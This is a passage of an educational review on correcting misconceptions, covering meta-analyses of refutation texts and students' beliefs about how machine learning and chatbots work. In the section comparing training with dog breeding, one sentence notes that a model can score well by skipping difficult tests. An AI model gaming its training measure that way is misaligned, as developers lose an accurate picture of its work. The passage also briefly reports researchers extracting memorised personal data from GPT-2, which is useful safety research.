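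Researchers have had even less success finding what makes the effect of refutation texts larger or smaller. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 294 effect sizes from 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished. Refutation texts had a consistent advantage over other texts, and none of the 26 characteristics examined changed it. Schroeder and Kucera likewise found no reliable difference by subject, age or type of test. This is encouraging for a teacher with a new topic, but 30 of Schroeder and Kucera's 44 comparisons used students in higher education, and only ten used primary, middle or secondary students. The effects in those ten were somewhat larger, at 0.49 to 0.71 on average.

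### Why one estimate is 0.41 and another 1.10

Other analyses found effects two or three times as large as Schroeder and Kucera's for much the same kind of text, so their lower figure doesn't seem to arise because reading a text does less than a whole lesson built around conflict or analogy. Paçacı's studies that used text-based materials had an average effect of 1.09, almost the same as the overall figure in that analysis. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues found 0.81 for refutation texts compared with traditional teaching. Armagan, Keskin and Akin (2017) found 1.18 for conceptual change texts in 42 studies, although Schroeder and Kucera say the 2017 paper gives different overall figures in different places.

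Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the comparison groups did. Schroeder and Kucera included a study only if both groups received the same general information, so the refutation was the main difference between them. Paçacı's comparison groups had traditional teaching. When a specially prepared unit replaces the usual one, students may also get more discussion, better materials and a more enthusiastic teacher, and the measured effect includes any benefit from these.

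The studies also differ in how students ended up in their groups. In 39 of Schroeder and Kucera's 44 comparisons, researchers assigned students at random, so one group was unlikely to be better to begin with. Only 33 of Paçacı's 218 studies were true experiments like these. Their average effect was 0.64, compared with 1.23 in the 162 quasi-experiments, which typically compare existing classes. Effects were also larger when researchers wrote their own test (1.17) than when they used an existing one (0.88), perhaps because a researcher's own test stays close to what the new lesson covered. Two-thirds of the studies came from Turkey, where the average was 1.28, compared with 0.66 to 0.88 in other regions. These characteristics overlap, so we can't subtract the difference associated with each one separately from 1.10.

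*Publication bias* can inflate any of these averages. A small study usually needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results, so small studies that found little tend to go unpublished. The biology studies fit this pattern closely. The average effect was 1.10 in studies with up to 60 students, 0.75 in midsize studies and 0.27 in those with more than about 120. But the largest studies Paçacı included still averaged 0.93, so study size accounts for much less of Paçacı's overall average of 1.10.

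Statistical corrections for missing studies don't settle how much publication bias affects these averages. One correction lowers Paçacı's average to 0.93, while a second gives 0.71 or 1.23, depending on which studies it assumes are missing. The second method gives 0.28 for Schroeder and Kucera's average. Schroeder and Kucera don't regard publication bias as a substantial problem, since other checks found little sign of it. Still, refutation texts had an average effect of 0.45 in journal articles and only 0.11 in the six comparisons from dissertations and theses, a gap that is hard to dismiss entirely.

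| | Overall effect | Estimate under stricter conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and Kucera | 0.41 | 0.28 after correction for missing studies |
| Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.27 in the largest studies |
| Paçacı | 1.10 | 0.64 in true experiments |

For a teacher, 0.41 is the safer estimate, though an effect nearer 0.3 would not be surprising. The 0.41 comes mostly from randomized comparisons and measures how much more students learn when a text they would read anyway also refutes the misconception. That is a good gain for a few added sentences. The extra length doesn't seem to explain it, because the effect was 0.45 even when the refutation text was less than 10% longer than the comparison text. A teacher who redesigns a whole unit might reasonably hope for more, but 0.64 is a more realistic figure than 1.10.

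### What happens to the old belief

Most of these figures come from tests given soon after a lesson. Of the 96 biology papers that Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues reviewed, only 16% included a delayed test, even though students often return to their earlier ideas. Schroeder and Kucera found no sign that the advantage of refutation texts shrinks with time. It was 0.39 on tests taken the same day and 0.43 on tests taken between eight days and a month later. Only two comparisons tested students after more than a month, and their average was 0.56.

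Students can forget some of what they learned even when their advantage over a comparison group holds steady, because both groups may slip back together. Mason and Geller found this in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*. They had 95 undergraduates judge six common misconceptions true or false, then read a refutation text about three of them and an ordinary text about the other three. The two kinds of text were nearly identical apart from the refutation. The students judged all six misconceptions again immediately after reading and two weeks later.

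| Share of misconceptions judged true | Before reading | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Ordinary text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

After two weeks, a fifth of the improvement from the refutation texts had disappeared, but their lead over ordinary texts had shrunk only from 19 percentage points to 16. Mason and Geller cite several other experiments in which the benefit persisted and several in which belief in the misconception returned to its original level.

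They also asked the students how surprising and how confusing each text was. Among students who had held a misconception, the odds of giving it up immediately nearly tripled with each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale, and the odds of having given it up two weeks later nearly doubled. Confusion made no detectable difference. This suggests that a teacher using cognitive conflict should aim for a result that is unexpected but easy to follow. This is only a correlation, though, and students who find a text surprising may differ in other ways from those who don't.

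Even students who answer correctly may keep the old belief. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this in 2012 by asking adults with many years of science education to judge statements as quickly as possible. Some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth," are true according to both science and naive intuition. Others use the same ideas, but science and intuition disagree about whether they are true, as with "The Earth revolves around the sun." People were slower and less accurate on these across ten subjects, including evolution, genetics and mechanics. The intuition probably still comes to mind and people have to overrule it. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the example about the Earth, because hardly any educated adult doubts that it goes around the sun.

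To explain how refutation texts work, Schroeder and Kucera adopt the view that people can't erase what is in long-term memory, so an old idea and a new one compete whenever a question brings both to mind. A refutation text presents the two side by side and links the old idea to the reasons against it. If this is right, conceptual change partly means learning to suppress the old idea, and teachers should expect the misconception to reappear when students are hurried or meet an unfamiliar example. Mason and Geller suspect that repeated refutations would slow the misconception's return, but their students read each text only once.

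### Whether corrections backfire

Some teachers hesitate to mention a misconception in case they strengthen it. This worry comes largely from a 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction came to believe it more firmly. Later researchers have mostly failed to find this *backfire effect*. In experiments that Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published in 2019, more than 10,000 people read corrections on 52 political issues chosen because backfire seemed likely, and none of the corrections reliably produced it.

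Research on science teaching also gives little reason to worry that repeating a misconception strengthens it. In Mason and Geller's experiment, belief in the misconceptions fell by about two-thirds immediately after students read texts that repeated them. Refutation texts did worse than the alternative in only five of Schroeder and Kucera's 44 comparisons, and none of the five differences was statistically significant. Even a significant difference wouldn't show that a refutation text had backfired, since students may have improved with both texts. On topics that people argue about outside school, the advantage of refutation texts ranged from almost none for a text about influenza (0.06) to large for one about genetically modified food (0.78).

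## The belief that AI follows rules its programmers wrote

For *Identifying Secondary School Students' Misconceptions about Machine Learning*, Marx, Witt and Leonhardt (2024) interviewed five students about face recognition and ChatGPT. They identified six misconceptions about machine learning, the general name for building systems by training. In *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding*, Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner (2026) kept five of the six. They merged the other, that users train the model, into "continuous learning" and added "quality through quantity" from other research. The table gives the later list and the expert account from the same paper.

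| Misconception | What the student believes | Expert account |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed behavior | Developers set out all or part of what the system does in advance | Developers program the model's structure and the training procedure, and training sets the parameters |
| Storage | The system saves its training data and looks things up in it | Once trained, the model no longer needs the training data |
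| Exactness | The output is precise and never wrong | The output is a prediction with some probability of being right |
| Continuous learning | The system keeps learning by itself while people use it | Learning happens in training, which is separate from use |
| Autonomous data acquisition | The system finds and chooses its own data | Developers collect the data or decide what to collect |
| Quality through quantity | A system with enough data works well, however poor the data | The data also has to represent the problem well |

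Five interviews are too few to show how common a belief is. In *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence*, Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies of school students, university students and teachers. They searched for studies in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and sorted the 110 ideas they found into 42 categories. The most common category, found in six studies, was a negative view of AI's effect on people and society. Five studies found that people attributed human characteristics to AI, and five found that people thought mainly of particular uses, such as robots and digital assistants. Only one category mentions programming, and it comes from a single study in which people defined AI in terms of programming and robotics.

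The belief in programmed behavior may still be common. Many of the 42 categories are hopes, fears or expectations, and some are correct, such as the idea that AI algorithms make mistakes. Asking medical students whether AI will replace radiologists doesn't reveal where they think its behavior comes from.

### Two forms of the belief, and how common it is

The strong form of this belief is that programmers wrote rules for everything the system does, so it needs no training. The weak form is that they wrote a first set of rules and the system built on it. Marx, Leonhardt and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight German students for *Exploring Students' Preinstructional Mental Models of Machine Learning*, and one of them held the weak form. He guessed that developers had given ChatGPT some handwritten grammar rules and a vocabulary, and that it then searched the internet by itself for more words.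 The weak form is probably harder to correct, because a student can accept what a teacher says about data and still think that the data only added to the programmers' rules.

When researchers ask children to explain AI in their own words, fewer than one in ten mention anything like programming. *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (Mertala and Fagerlund, 2023) surveyed 195 pupils in spring 2021. Twelve (6.2%) described AI as a machine with knowledge or intelligence installed in advance, while 35 described it as humanlike. *Finnish primary school students' conceptions of machine learning* (Mertala, Fagerlund and colleagues, 2024) found that 7.6% of 197 pupils thought machine learning was about coding, compared with 34% who thought it was about teaching machines. *What Do Children Think About AI* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher, 2026) asked 233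 pupils in Cyprus, aged 9 to 12, what AI is, and seven (3%) said that humans develop or program it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Everyday Life of Younger School-Age Children* (Lazarová and Zikl) asked 2,209 Czech fifth-graders for words related to AI, and they mostly named things such as robots, computers and the internet, and less often programming or algorithms.

These figures count what pupils mentioned, which may differ a good deal from what they believe. A pupil who writes only "robots" may well assume that someone programmed the robots, and 68 of the Cypriot pupils said they didn't know what AI was. Some of the counted answers also aren't examples of the misconception. One Finnish pupil wrote that AI is knowledge fed into a computer, which is closer to the storage belief, and a Cypriot pupil wrote that humans created AI to help them, which is true. Another Cypriot pupil gave better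 evidence of the misconception, reasoning that AI is "not smarter than a human because the human programmed it." That conclusion is wrong even for handwritten software, since a chess program can easily beat the person who wrote it.

Multiple-choice questions can avoid some of these problems, but only if each option makes a single claim. *Ask Me Anything* (2025), a study of a chatbot for children, asked users how the chatbot answered their questions. One option was that it is "programmed by smart people who give answers to it and browses the internet." The researchers counted this option as partly correct, although a child who chose it might have believed only half of it.

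It's also unclear how firmly pupils hold the belief. Only 18.4% of the pupils Mertala and Fagerlund surveyed rated their knowledge of AI as good, and the researchers conclude that most of the misconceptions were superficial. The pupils therefore seem more likely to have made up an explanation for the questionnaire than to have had a settled theory. But they were all in primary school, and older students who have had several years of programming lessons might be surer of the belief.

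### Do students carry it over from programming?

Marx and colleagues suggest that students believe AI follows rules its programmers wrote because they apply what they know about ordinary programs to trained models. *Mapping data literacy trajectories in K-12 education* (2026) explains why school might encourage them to do this. In most computing lessons, students solve a problem by working out the steps and writing them as a program, which they can in principle prove correct. Developers of a trained model instead use statistics to show how well it works.

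When a student is building a simple game and her character walks through a wall, she looks for the faulty instruction, changes it, and sees the character stop. After a few years of this, she has good reason to think that computers do what someone has told them to do. If a teacher then asks how a chatbot answers questions, "someone programmed it" is a sensible guess. According to Marx and colleagues, Hitron and colleagues observed something similar in a 2019 study, where students who struggled to explain the inner logic of a machine learning system fell back on familiar ideas from programming.

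Language may contribute too. The Finnish word for computer, *tietokone*, literally means "knowledge machine," and Mertala and Fagerlund suspect it encourages children to think that AI has knowledge installed in advance. This can't be the whole explanation, because German students express similar beliefs and the German word is *Computer*.

If students carry the belief over from programming, programming lessons should affect how they explain AI. One experiment seems to count against this. In *Does Any AI-Based Activity Contribute to Develop AI Conception*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2024) worked with twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes in Turin. All the children had three programming lessons, on loops, conditions and events, and then took a test. Six of the classes, chosen at random within each school, had four more lessons, in which the children programmed a small robot to avoid obstacles,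 follow a line and obey spoken commands. The other six continued with their normal schooling. All the children then took the test again.

Part of the test had 26 questions about the robot's mind, such as whether it can understand. The total score could range from 0, for a child who attributed no mental states to the robot, to 52.

| Group | Children | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
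| Programming and robot lessons | 110 | 20.8 | 19.8 |
| Programming lessons only | 82 | 22.0 | 20.4 |

Neither group changed significantly. Marx and colleagues take this as a sign that ideas about programming and ideas about AI may develop independently, which would be awkward for their own explanation of the belief. But the experiment is a weak test of that explanation, for three reasons:

- It measured whether children thought the robot had a mind. A child could stop thinking so, or go on thinking so, without changing her view of who wrote its behavior.
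- Both groups had already had programming lessons before the first test, so any carryover from those lessons would have been there from the start.
- The robot ran mostly on rules that the children wrote themselves. To avoid obstacles, for example, it drove forward until its sensor detected something and then turned. "Someone programmed it" is the right explanation for this robot, and Baldoni and colleagues wanted the children to learn exactly that.

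The experiment shows that children can write a machine's rules and still think that it understands. A teacher therefore can't assume that a student who believes a machine is programmed has rejected the idea that it has a mind, or the reverse. To test the carryover explanation, researchers would need to ask students, before and after their first programming lessons, where a chatbot's behavior comes from, and compare their answers with those of students who had no such lessons.

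### What developers really do write

The belief is hard to correct partly because much of it is true. Developers write the code that defines and trains a model, as well as several other things that influence what a chatbot says.

*Instructions.* A company that offers a chatbot usually gives the model written instructions before the user's first message, for example to keep answers short or decline to give legal advice. These instructions are part of the model's input, even though they look a lot like rules. The model's response to them depends on its training, and it sometimes fails to follow them, whereas a line of ordinary code does the same thing every time it runs.

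A company may publish a document, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describing how its model should behave. People chose every word of it, but it affects the model only through training, which may not produce the behavior the document describes.

A filter that checks requests or answers can be a handwritten list of forbidden words or another trained model. Either way, a student is right to say that people decided Claude Fable 5.1 should block some biology questions.

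Some systems that people call AI have no trained model. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred rules that its developers had written with the help of doctors. The characters in many video games also follow handwritten rules. Students taught that "AI is trained, not programmed" will be wrong about these systems.

The false claim is therefore only that programmers wrote the rules a trained model uses to turn an input into an output. A student can correctly believe that people wrote the training code, chose the data and the measure, gave the chatbot its instructions and added a filter. She can also say that the model follows rules, if she means regularities it picked up in training. In the test that Marx and colleagues used, the correct statement about ChatGPT is that it generates text "using rules it has learned itself."

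Teachers can accidentally blur this distinction. Marx and colleagues tested 83 ninth-graders and found that fewer marked that correct statement as true after a workshop that emphasized the role of developers. The researchers suspect that this emphasis caused the drop. The review by Bewersdorff and colleagues runs a similar risk. It answers the idea that AI is complex and unpredictable by saying that AI systems are "designed and programmed by humans." This is true of the training code, but a student with the misconception would take it as confirmation.

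A good way to find out what a student means by "programmed" is to ask how someone would fix a mistake. Suppose a chatbot says that Paris is in Italy. Could an engineer find and correct the line of code responsible? A student with the misconception will say yes. Another student might suggest a filter that blocks the sentence. That could work, so the teacher should then ask what would have to change in the model itself.

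### Is it the same mistake as the one about giraffes?

The belief in programmed behavior resembles the belief that giraffes have long necks because they needed them. The argument that the two are the same kind of mistake goes like this:

1. A giraffe's neck suits tall trees, and a chatbot's answers suit the questions people ask. In both cases we want to know why the fit is so good.
2. A long process of selection produced the fit. Over many generations, giraffes with longer necks left more offspring. Over many training steps, changes to the parameters that improved the score were the ones that happened.
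3. Nobody steered either process step by step or had to know in advance how the result would work.
4. A student who explains the neck by need, or the answers by programmers' rules, goes straight from the purpose to the result and leaves the process out.
5. Both students therefore make the same mistake, which is to overlook a selection process that no one steers step by step.

Step 4 correctly identifies what the students leave out, but the students replace it with different things. The student who says giraffes needed long necks usually doesn't imagine that anyone planned them, while the student who says AI is "programmed" does imagine a planner. The closest match to the programmer in biology would be a designer who made the giraffe. A student would come closest to applying the need-based view to AI by saying that a chatbot became good at answering questions because it had to.

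Step 2 also hides a difference between evolution and training. In evolution, the mix of giraffes in the population changes, but no giraffe's neck grows in response to the trees. In training, a single set of parameters changes in response to its own score, so a student is right to picture the model itself gradually adjusting. If she follows the comparison too closely, she may conclude that developers build thousands of chatbots and keep the best one. The comparison works best for reinforcement learning, because training can select among the model's varied answers.

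A more serious objection to step 3 is that developers choose the training measure. People decide what counts as a good answer from a chatbot, whereas nobody decided that leaving more offspring would count as success in nature. They also choose the data, check the results and step in when something goes wrong, as the K2 Team did when its small models began to repeat themselves.

This objection seems correct, and it makes dog breeding a better comparison than natural selection. A breeder has a clear aim and decides which dogs will have puppies, but doesn't write any dog's genes and may get traits that nobody wanted. Similarly, developers choose a measure, but a model may do well on it through behavior that none of them chose, such as skipping difficult tests to get a passing score. Breeding also gives teachers a familiar starting point for cognitive bridging, and it makes clear that people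 are responsible for the result without suggesting that they wrote it.

None of the studies above tested whether the two beliefs are related. Mertala and Fagerlund mention natural selection, but only as another idea that many people understand poorly even after studying biology in college. Chi's theory suggests the beliefs are related, because both would involve mistaking an emergent process for a direct one. Researchers could test this by asking the same students about giraffes, chatbots and blood circulation. Weaker students will tend to do badly on all three, so a correlation between the giraffe and chatbot answers alone wouldn't prove much. But if need-based answers about giraffes predicted "programmed" answers about chatbots better than mistakes about circulation did, the two beliefs would probably have something in common.

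## The belief that AI stores answers, looks them up or keeps learning from each user

A student who accepts that no programmer wrote a chatbot's answers still has to explain where they come from. If a chatbot correctly says that Paris is in France, she might believe that it saved this sentence during training and retrieved it (the *storage* belief), that it just read the answer on a website (the *lookup* belief), or that it learns from every conversation and an earlier user told it about Paris (the *continuous learning* belief).

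Students often mix these beliefs. The German student who thought that ChatGPT searched the internet by itself for more words combined at least two of them. But the beliefs differ about where the information is, so they lead to different mistakes.

### Who holds each belief

The belief that AI stores data and looks it up appears when people describe AI in their own words. Marx and colleagues interviewed eight students in 2023, most of whom assumed that a system keeps its training data and compares each new input with it. *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection*, a 2024 study, examined ideas about ChatGPT that future physics teachers revealed while doing other tasks. Nobody had asked them how ChatGPT works, and their most common idea was that it is a database.

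Technical training doesn't reliably remove the belief. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students why language models make things up. Some said the model searches a database and invents an answer when it can't find one. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data." Others in the same program said there is no database, and many correctly mentioned statistical prediction. The belief may also be older than chatbots, since Marx and colleagues cite a 2016 review reporting that children often saw computers as all-knowing stores of data.

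The belief that AI looks up answers is easy to find among younger students. In a workshop described in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the 26 middle-school girls mostly compared ChatGPT to Google or "an advanced Alexa." Some wondered why anyone would pay for a version of something so similar to a free search engine. Some university students hold the belief too. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) found that some first-year students blamed wrong answers on failed web searches. Such explanations, which the study counted together with supposed translation errors, became rarer after the students trained a small model.

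Other answers are hard to classify. Wenzhou-Kean University's *The "Black Box" in the Classroom* (2026) summarizes Bråten, Latini and Strømsø's survey of 267 Norwegian high school students, in which 183 said that ChatGPT bases its text on data from the internet. That is true of its training, but a student who thinks it searches the web for every answer would say the same. Only 33 students understood that it works by predicting text.

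*Ask Me Anything* has a similar problem with continuous learning. After using the study's chatbot, 31 of the children, from first, sixth and seventh grade, answered a survey question about how it answers questions and could choose more than one option.

| How the chatbot answers | Children who chose it |
|---|---|
| It is a smart computer program that learns from questions and answers | 24 |
| It searches the internet | 3 |
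| Smart people programmed it and gave it answers, and it uses the internet | 5 |
| Not sure | 8 |

The most popular option could mean either that the program learned from example questions and answers during training, which is roughly right, or that it was learning from the questions the children were typing, which is wrong. *Ask Me Anything* treats this choice as a possible sign that children understand machine learning, but the option's wording fits both readings. The study also counts "searches the internet" as partly correct, although the program it describes had no search tool and just sent each question to an OpenAI model along with the child's age range and chosen topic.

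One seventh-grader's session suggests how a child could come to think a chatbot is learning from him. He asked about the television show *Dinosaur Train*, and the chatbot replied that it could only answer questions about dinosaurs. He corrected a spelling mistake and got the same refusal. When he typed the same question again, the chatbot described the show. Chance is a more likely explanation for the change than the adaptability of AI systems, which the researchers say it illustrates. The model picks its words partly at random, and the researchers had chosen a setting that makes its answers vary more.

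### What training leaves behind

The word table built from "Paris is in France. Rome is in Italy. Paris is old." shows what is wrong with all three beliefs. After counting the words, a person can delete the three sentences and the table will work exactly as before. Generating any number of sentences from the table doesn't change it. If someone later writes "Paris is large," the table won't produce "large" until someone adds that sentence's words to the count.

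A large language model works the same way in these respects. It answers from its fixed parameters and the text it has been given, without consulting the training examples. The parameters couldn't hold a full copy of the examples anyway. The largest K2-Horizon model has one parameter for roughly every 40 tokens of its pretraining text. A parameter typically takes up two bytes, which is too little to specify even one token from a vocabulary of 250,000. At best, the parameters hold a heavily compressed version that has lost most of the exact wording.

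Students' beliefs are accurate for some other systems. A method called nearest neighbors keeps its training examples and classifies a new case by finding the most similar ones. The beliefs are partly accurate for face recognition on a phone, which keeps data on its owner's face but doesn't need the many other faces that developers used to train the model. Some systems keep learning as people use them, according to the University of Sydney (2025), but they usually do a single job, such as recommending films on Netflix.

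Chatbots are confusing because they hold information in several places. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory. *Parametric memory* is whatever the model's parameters encode. *Contextual memory* is the text in the model's current input, including the conversation so far. *External memory* consists of logs, user profiles and documents that the company keeps outside the model, and software can copy parts of it into the input. If a student corrects a chatbot and it uses the correction two messages later, it is using contextual memory, because the correction is still in the input and the parameters haven't changed.

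### Why current products seem to prove students right

People who believe AI stores answers are right that a model can reproduce text from its training data. A chatbot asked for the opening of a famous speech, for example, will probably give it word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data. Some contained names and phone numbers, and some appeared in only one training document.

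But a model can reproduce a sentence without having a saved copy. Two-thirds of the sentences that the word table produces from "Paris" are exact copies of training sentences, even though the table contains only pairs of words. A famous speech appears on so many web pages that training makes each next word almost certain. Students are wrong to treat every answer as a copy. Lin says that most outputs recombine patterns from many sources, and recommends checking whether a given output matches the training text. Outsiders can seldom check this, because few developers publish their training text.

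**Searching the web.** Many chatbots now search the web, so the belief that AI looks up answers is sometimes a fair description of what a student has just seen. The model writes a search query, ordinary software runs it, and the software adds text from the results to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from this longer input. On FreshQA, a test that includes questions about recent events, adding search results improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6% to 49.0%, according to Lin.

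Not every chatbot answer comes from a search. When a chatbot does search, the model still writes the answer and can misreport a page it has been given. Teachers can also overcorrect and leave students believing that chatbots never look anything up. AI for Education's *GenAI Misconceptions*, a resource for schools, lists "GenAI is limited to its training data" as a misconception, because many tools can search.

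**Keeping notes about a user.** A chatbot can seem to have learned from a student when it uses a record of earlier chats to greet her by name and ask about last week's exam. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) explains that early systems put the whole chat history into the input. Long histories made the answers worse, so developers turned to summaries and to software that retrieves only the relevant notes. ChatGPT's memory feature extracts facts about a user and keeps them from one chat to the next.

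People who believe the model keeps learning from each user are right that the product has kept something, but it keeps this as notes in that user's account. The model's parameters are the same for everybody. The notes may not be in the user's own words. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes a ChatGPT memory entry recording that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

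**Training later models on conversations.** Companies may also save conversations and use some of them to train a future model, so a student who says that chatbots learn from their users is partly right. But the learning happens in a separate training run, after the company has chosen what to include, and it affects users only when the company releases the new model. Whether a particular conversation is used depends on the company's policy and often on the user's settings.

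### What a test question has to specify

"Does ChatGPT look up its answers on the internet?" has no single correct answer in 2026, and a student who says yes may have seen it search. A question that detects the lookup belief needs a chatbot with search switched off and an event that happened after its training ended. One example is "A chatbot's training data ends in June, and its web search is switched off. In October, you ask it who won yesterday's match. Could it know?" A student with the lookup belief will say yes.

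Solyst and colleagues' workshop shows why this detail matters. One girl, judging a list of scientific papers, reasoned that the relevant information "might not be in the software at the time." Solyst and colleagues credit the students with understanding that ChatGPT is limited by the data it has access to. Her phrase "at the time" could refer to when ChatGPT's training ended or to what was on the web when someone asked. They could have found out which she meant by asking her whether ChatGPT would know about a paper published yesterday if search were switched off.

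A question about continuous learning needs even more detail. Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that her school's new mascot is an otter. The next day Leo, using his own account, asks the same chatbot what the mascot is. The question has to say that search is off, that the accounts don't share memory and that the company hasn't changed the model. A student who expects the chatbot to tell Leo about the otter has the misconception. The teacher should then ask what happens if Maya returns with the memory feature on. The chatbot may well mention the otter, and a student who has only memorized "chatbots don't learn from users" will get this wrong.

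To address the belief that AI stores answers, the teacher can ask what would happen to a finished model if the company deleted all its training files. Its answers would not change, provided search was off and no documents were attached. This is a better question than whether the model "remembers" its training data, because a student who has seen it recite a poem can reasonably say that it does.

The table lists wrong predictions that each belief should lead a student to make about a chatbot with search switched off and no new training.

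| Belief | Privacy | Freshness | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | If the company deletes my essay from its training files, the model forgets it | Adding a document to those files updates the model | The model can show the saved passage behind any answer |
| Lookup | If I take down my web page, the chatbot can no longer repeat what it said | The chatbot knows this morning's news | Any article it names is one it has just read |
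| Continuous learning | A secret I type tonight could reach a stranger tomorrow through the model | Other users keep the model up to date | If I correct a false reference, the next user gets the right one |

Researchers haven't yet tested whether students with different beliefs make these different errors, but errors about sources are common. Shoufan and Esmaeil collected 87 comments about hallucination problems, and nearly a quarter concerned wrong or nonexistent sources. Some students said they check an answer by asking the chatbot where it came from. That makes sense if the chatbot looked the answer up, but without search, it generates the reference the same way it generates the answer. One student who asked got sources that didn't exist. In the workshop by Solyst and colleagues, 55% of the girls accepted an incorrect list of seven papers, one of them persuaded by the "dates and specific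 years."

A half-learned correction could do the most harm in matters of privacy. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that most users wrongly assume that sensitive things they tell a chatbot stay within that chat. A lesson that stops at "the model doesn't learn from you" would encourage that assumption. The American Psychological Association warns authors that whoever runs an AI system will likely have access to what they enter. Lin criticizes this warning for lumping together different kinds of storage. The criticism is technically fair, but the warning is a sensible default for a student about to type something private.

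About half of the children in *Ask Me Anything* said they would tell the chatbot a secret or ask it for advice. The study quotes two refusals, and both express distrust of an AI or an app. Neither mentions who might read the secret, although the researchers were recording the screen and logging every question.

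## The belief that AI has a human mind, and the reply that it only predicts words

A child who would tell a chatbot a secret may think of it as a kind of friend. *Anthropomorphism* means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. With AI, it usually runs together four claims:

- The system learns the way people do.
- It understands what it reads and writes.
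- It has feelings.
- It has intentions, meaning that it wants things and acts to get them.

Any of these four claims could be true without the others. A newborn baby feels hunger before it understands words, and a chess program with handwritten rules plays to win without feeling anything. Teachers often answer all four by saying that a chatbot only predicts the next word. That answer is out of date, and a student who believes it will make predictable mistakes too.

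### What children say about AI's mind

Mertala and Fagerlund surveyed Finnish fifth- and sixth-graders in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Of the three misconceptions they found, the most common was that AI is humanlike, which 35 of the 195 pupils (18%) expressed. One pupil wrote that robots can think, another that AI can have "its own emotions and personalities," and others called it a lifeform or a species. Some of these ideas came from films, and some may have come from voice assistants. When asked whether it is a robot, Apple's Siri might reply that virtual assistants have feelings too.

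The 18% covers all four claims, so it doesn't show how many pupils thought AI has feelings. Some of the answers were also wrong in 2021 but are more accurate now. For example, Mertala and Fagerlund counted it as a misconception when a pupil wrote that AI means a device with "similar intelligence and knowledge as humans." That is now a reasonable description of what the best systems can do, though not of how they do it.

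In a narrower study, *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) had 106 children in grades 3 to 8 solve colored-grid puzzles at a university open day in the United States. For each puzzle, the children worked out a rule from examples and applied it to a new grid. They then wrote down whether they thought AI could solve the puzzles, and how.

| How AI would solve them | Children | Example |
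|---|---|---|
| It is simply smart | 34 | "cause they are robots and are very smart" |
| It finds patterns in data | 38 | "if it gets enough data to train, then it can learn" |
| It applies rules or knowledge it was given | 34 | "AI can solve the puzzles because they are coded to be able to" |

The first answer became less common in higher grades and disappeared after grade 6, while the second became the most common by grade 7. Only 21 of the children were in grades 7 and 8, so the evidence for the trend in those grades is weak.

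"It is simply smart" is a poor explanation, but it isn't clearly anthropomorphic. A child who says that AI is smart because it is a robot may be thinking of a powerful machine rather than a person. Whichever explanation they gave, the children tended to think that AI couldn't deal with emotions or human experience. In an earlier session, eight children invented puzzles they expected to find easy and AI to find hard. A nine-year-old girl asked, "How do you start a relationship?" and offered four answers: fight, get to know each other, walk away, or nothing. Her reason was that AI doesn't know about relationships. She may well be right that a chatbot has no relationships, but any current chatbot would still pick the right answer to her question.

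Children's comments on how a chatbot sounds are harder to interpret. In *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) had 37 American fifth-graders rate several chatbots. One child found a chatbot "almost like a real person," and another called one "emotionless." Both were judging a chatbot's manner, and we can't tell from either comment whether the child thought the chatbot had a mind.

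In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots and set their traits on a scale from 1 to 3. Elementary and middle school students made their chatbots sound more confident (2.68 and 2.62 on average) than high school students did (2.29). High school students chose the most transparency, a setting that made the chatbot explain its limits. These differences are tentative because each age group took a different course.

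Some children judged a chatbot's character as they would a person's. A teacher described a pupil who couldn't trust a chatbot based on a story character because the character had eaten a whole picnic. Other children judged chatbots as tools. Several middle school students built chatbots to give wrong answers, and one of them still called their own chatbots trustworthy because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well."

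After the course, the middle and high school students rated their understanding of AI much higher than before. But they also agreed slightly more with the statement "I sometimes treat AI chatbots as if they have human feelings or thoughts," though that change could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that anthropomorphism is hard to reduce by teaching. The statement is about how students *treat* chatbots, so someone who says "please" to one could agree without believing that it has feelings. These students had also just spent several lessons giving chatbots personalities.

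Reducing anthropomorphism might not reduce misplaced trust. Ozturk and colleagues cite work by Hoehl and colleagues in which humanlike features influenced older children less than younger ones, but the older children were more likely to trust information from machines.

### Whether to avoid "thinks" and "learns"

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students' mental models of AI* advises teachers to avoid describing AI in human terms. The foundation, a British charity that supports computing education, suggests replacing "listens," "understands" and "creates" with "records," "processes" and "generates." It also advises teachers to say "an AI system" instead of "an AI," and to mention the developers, so that "the AI system learns" becomes "AI developers trained the system to…"

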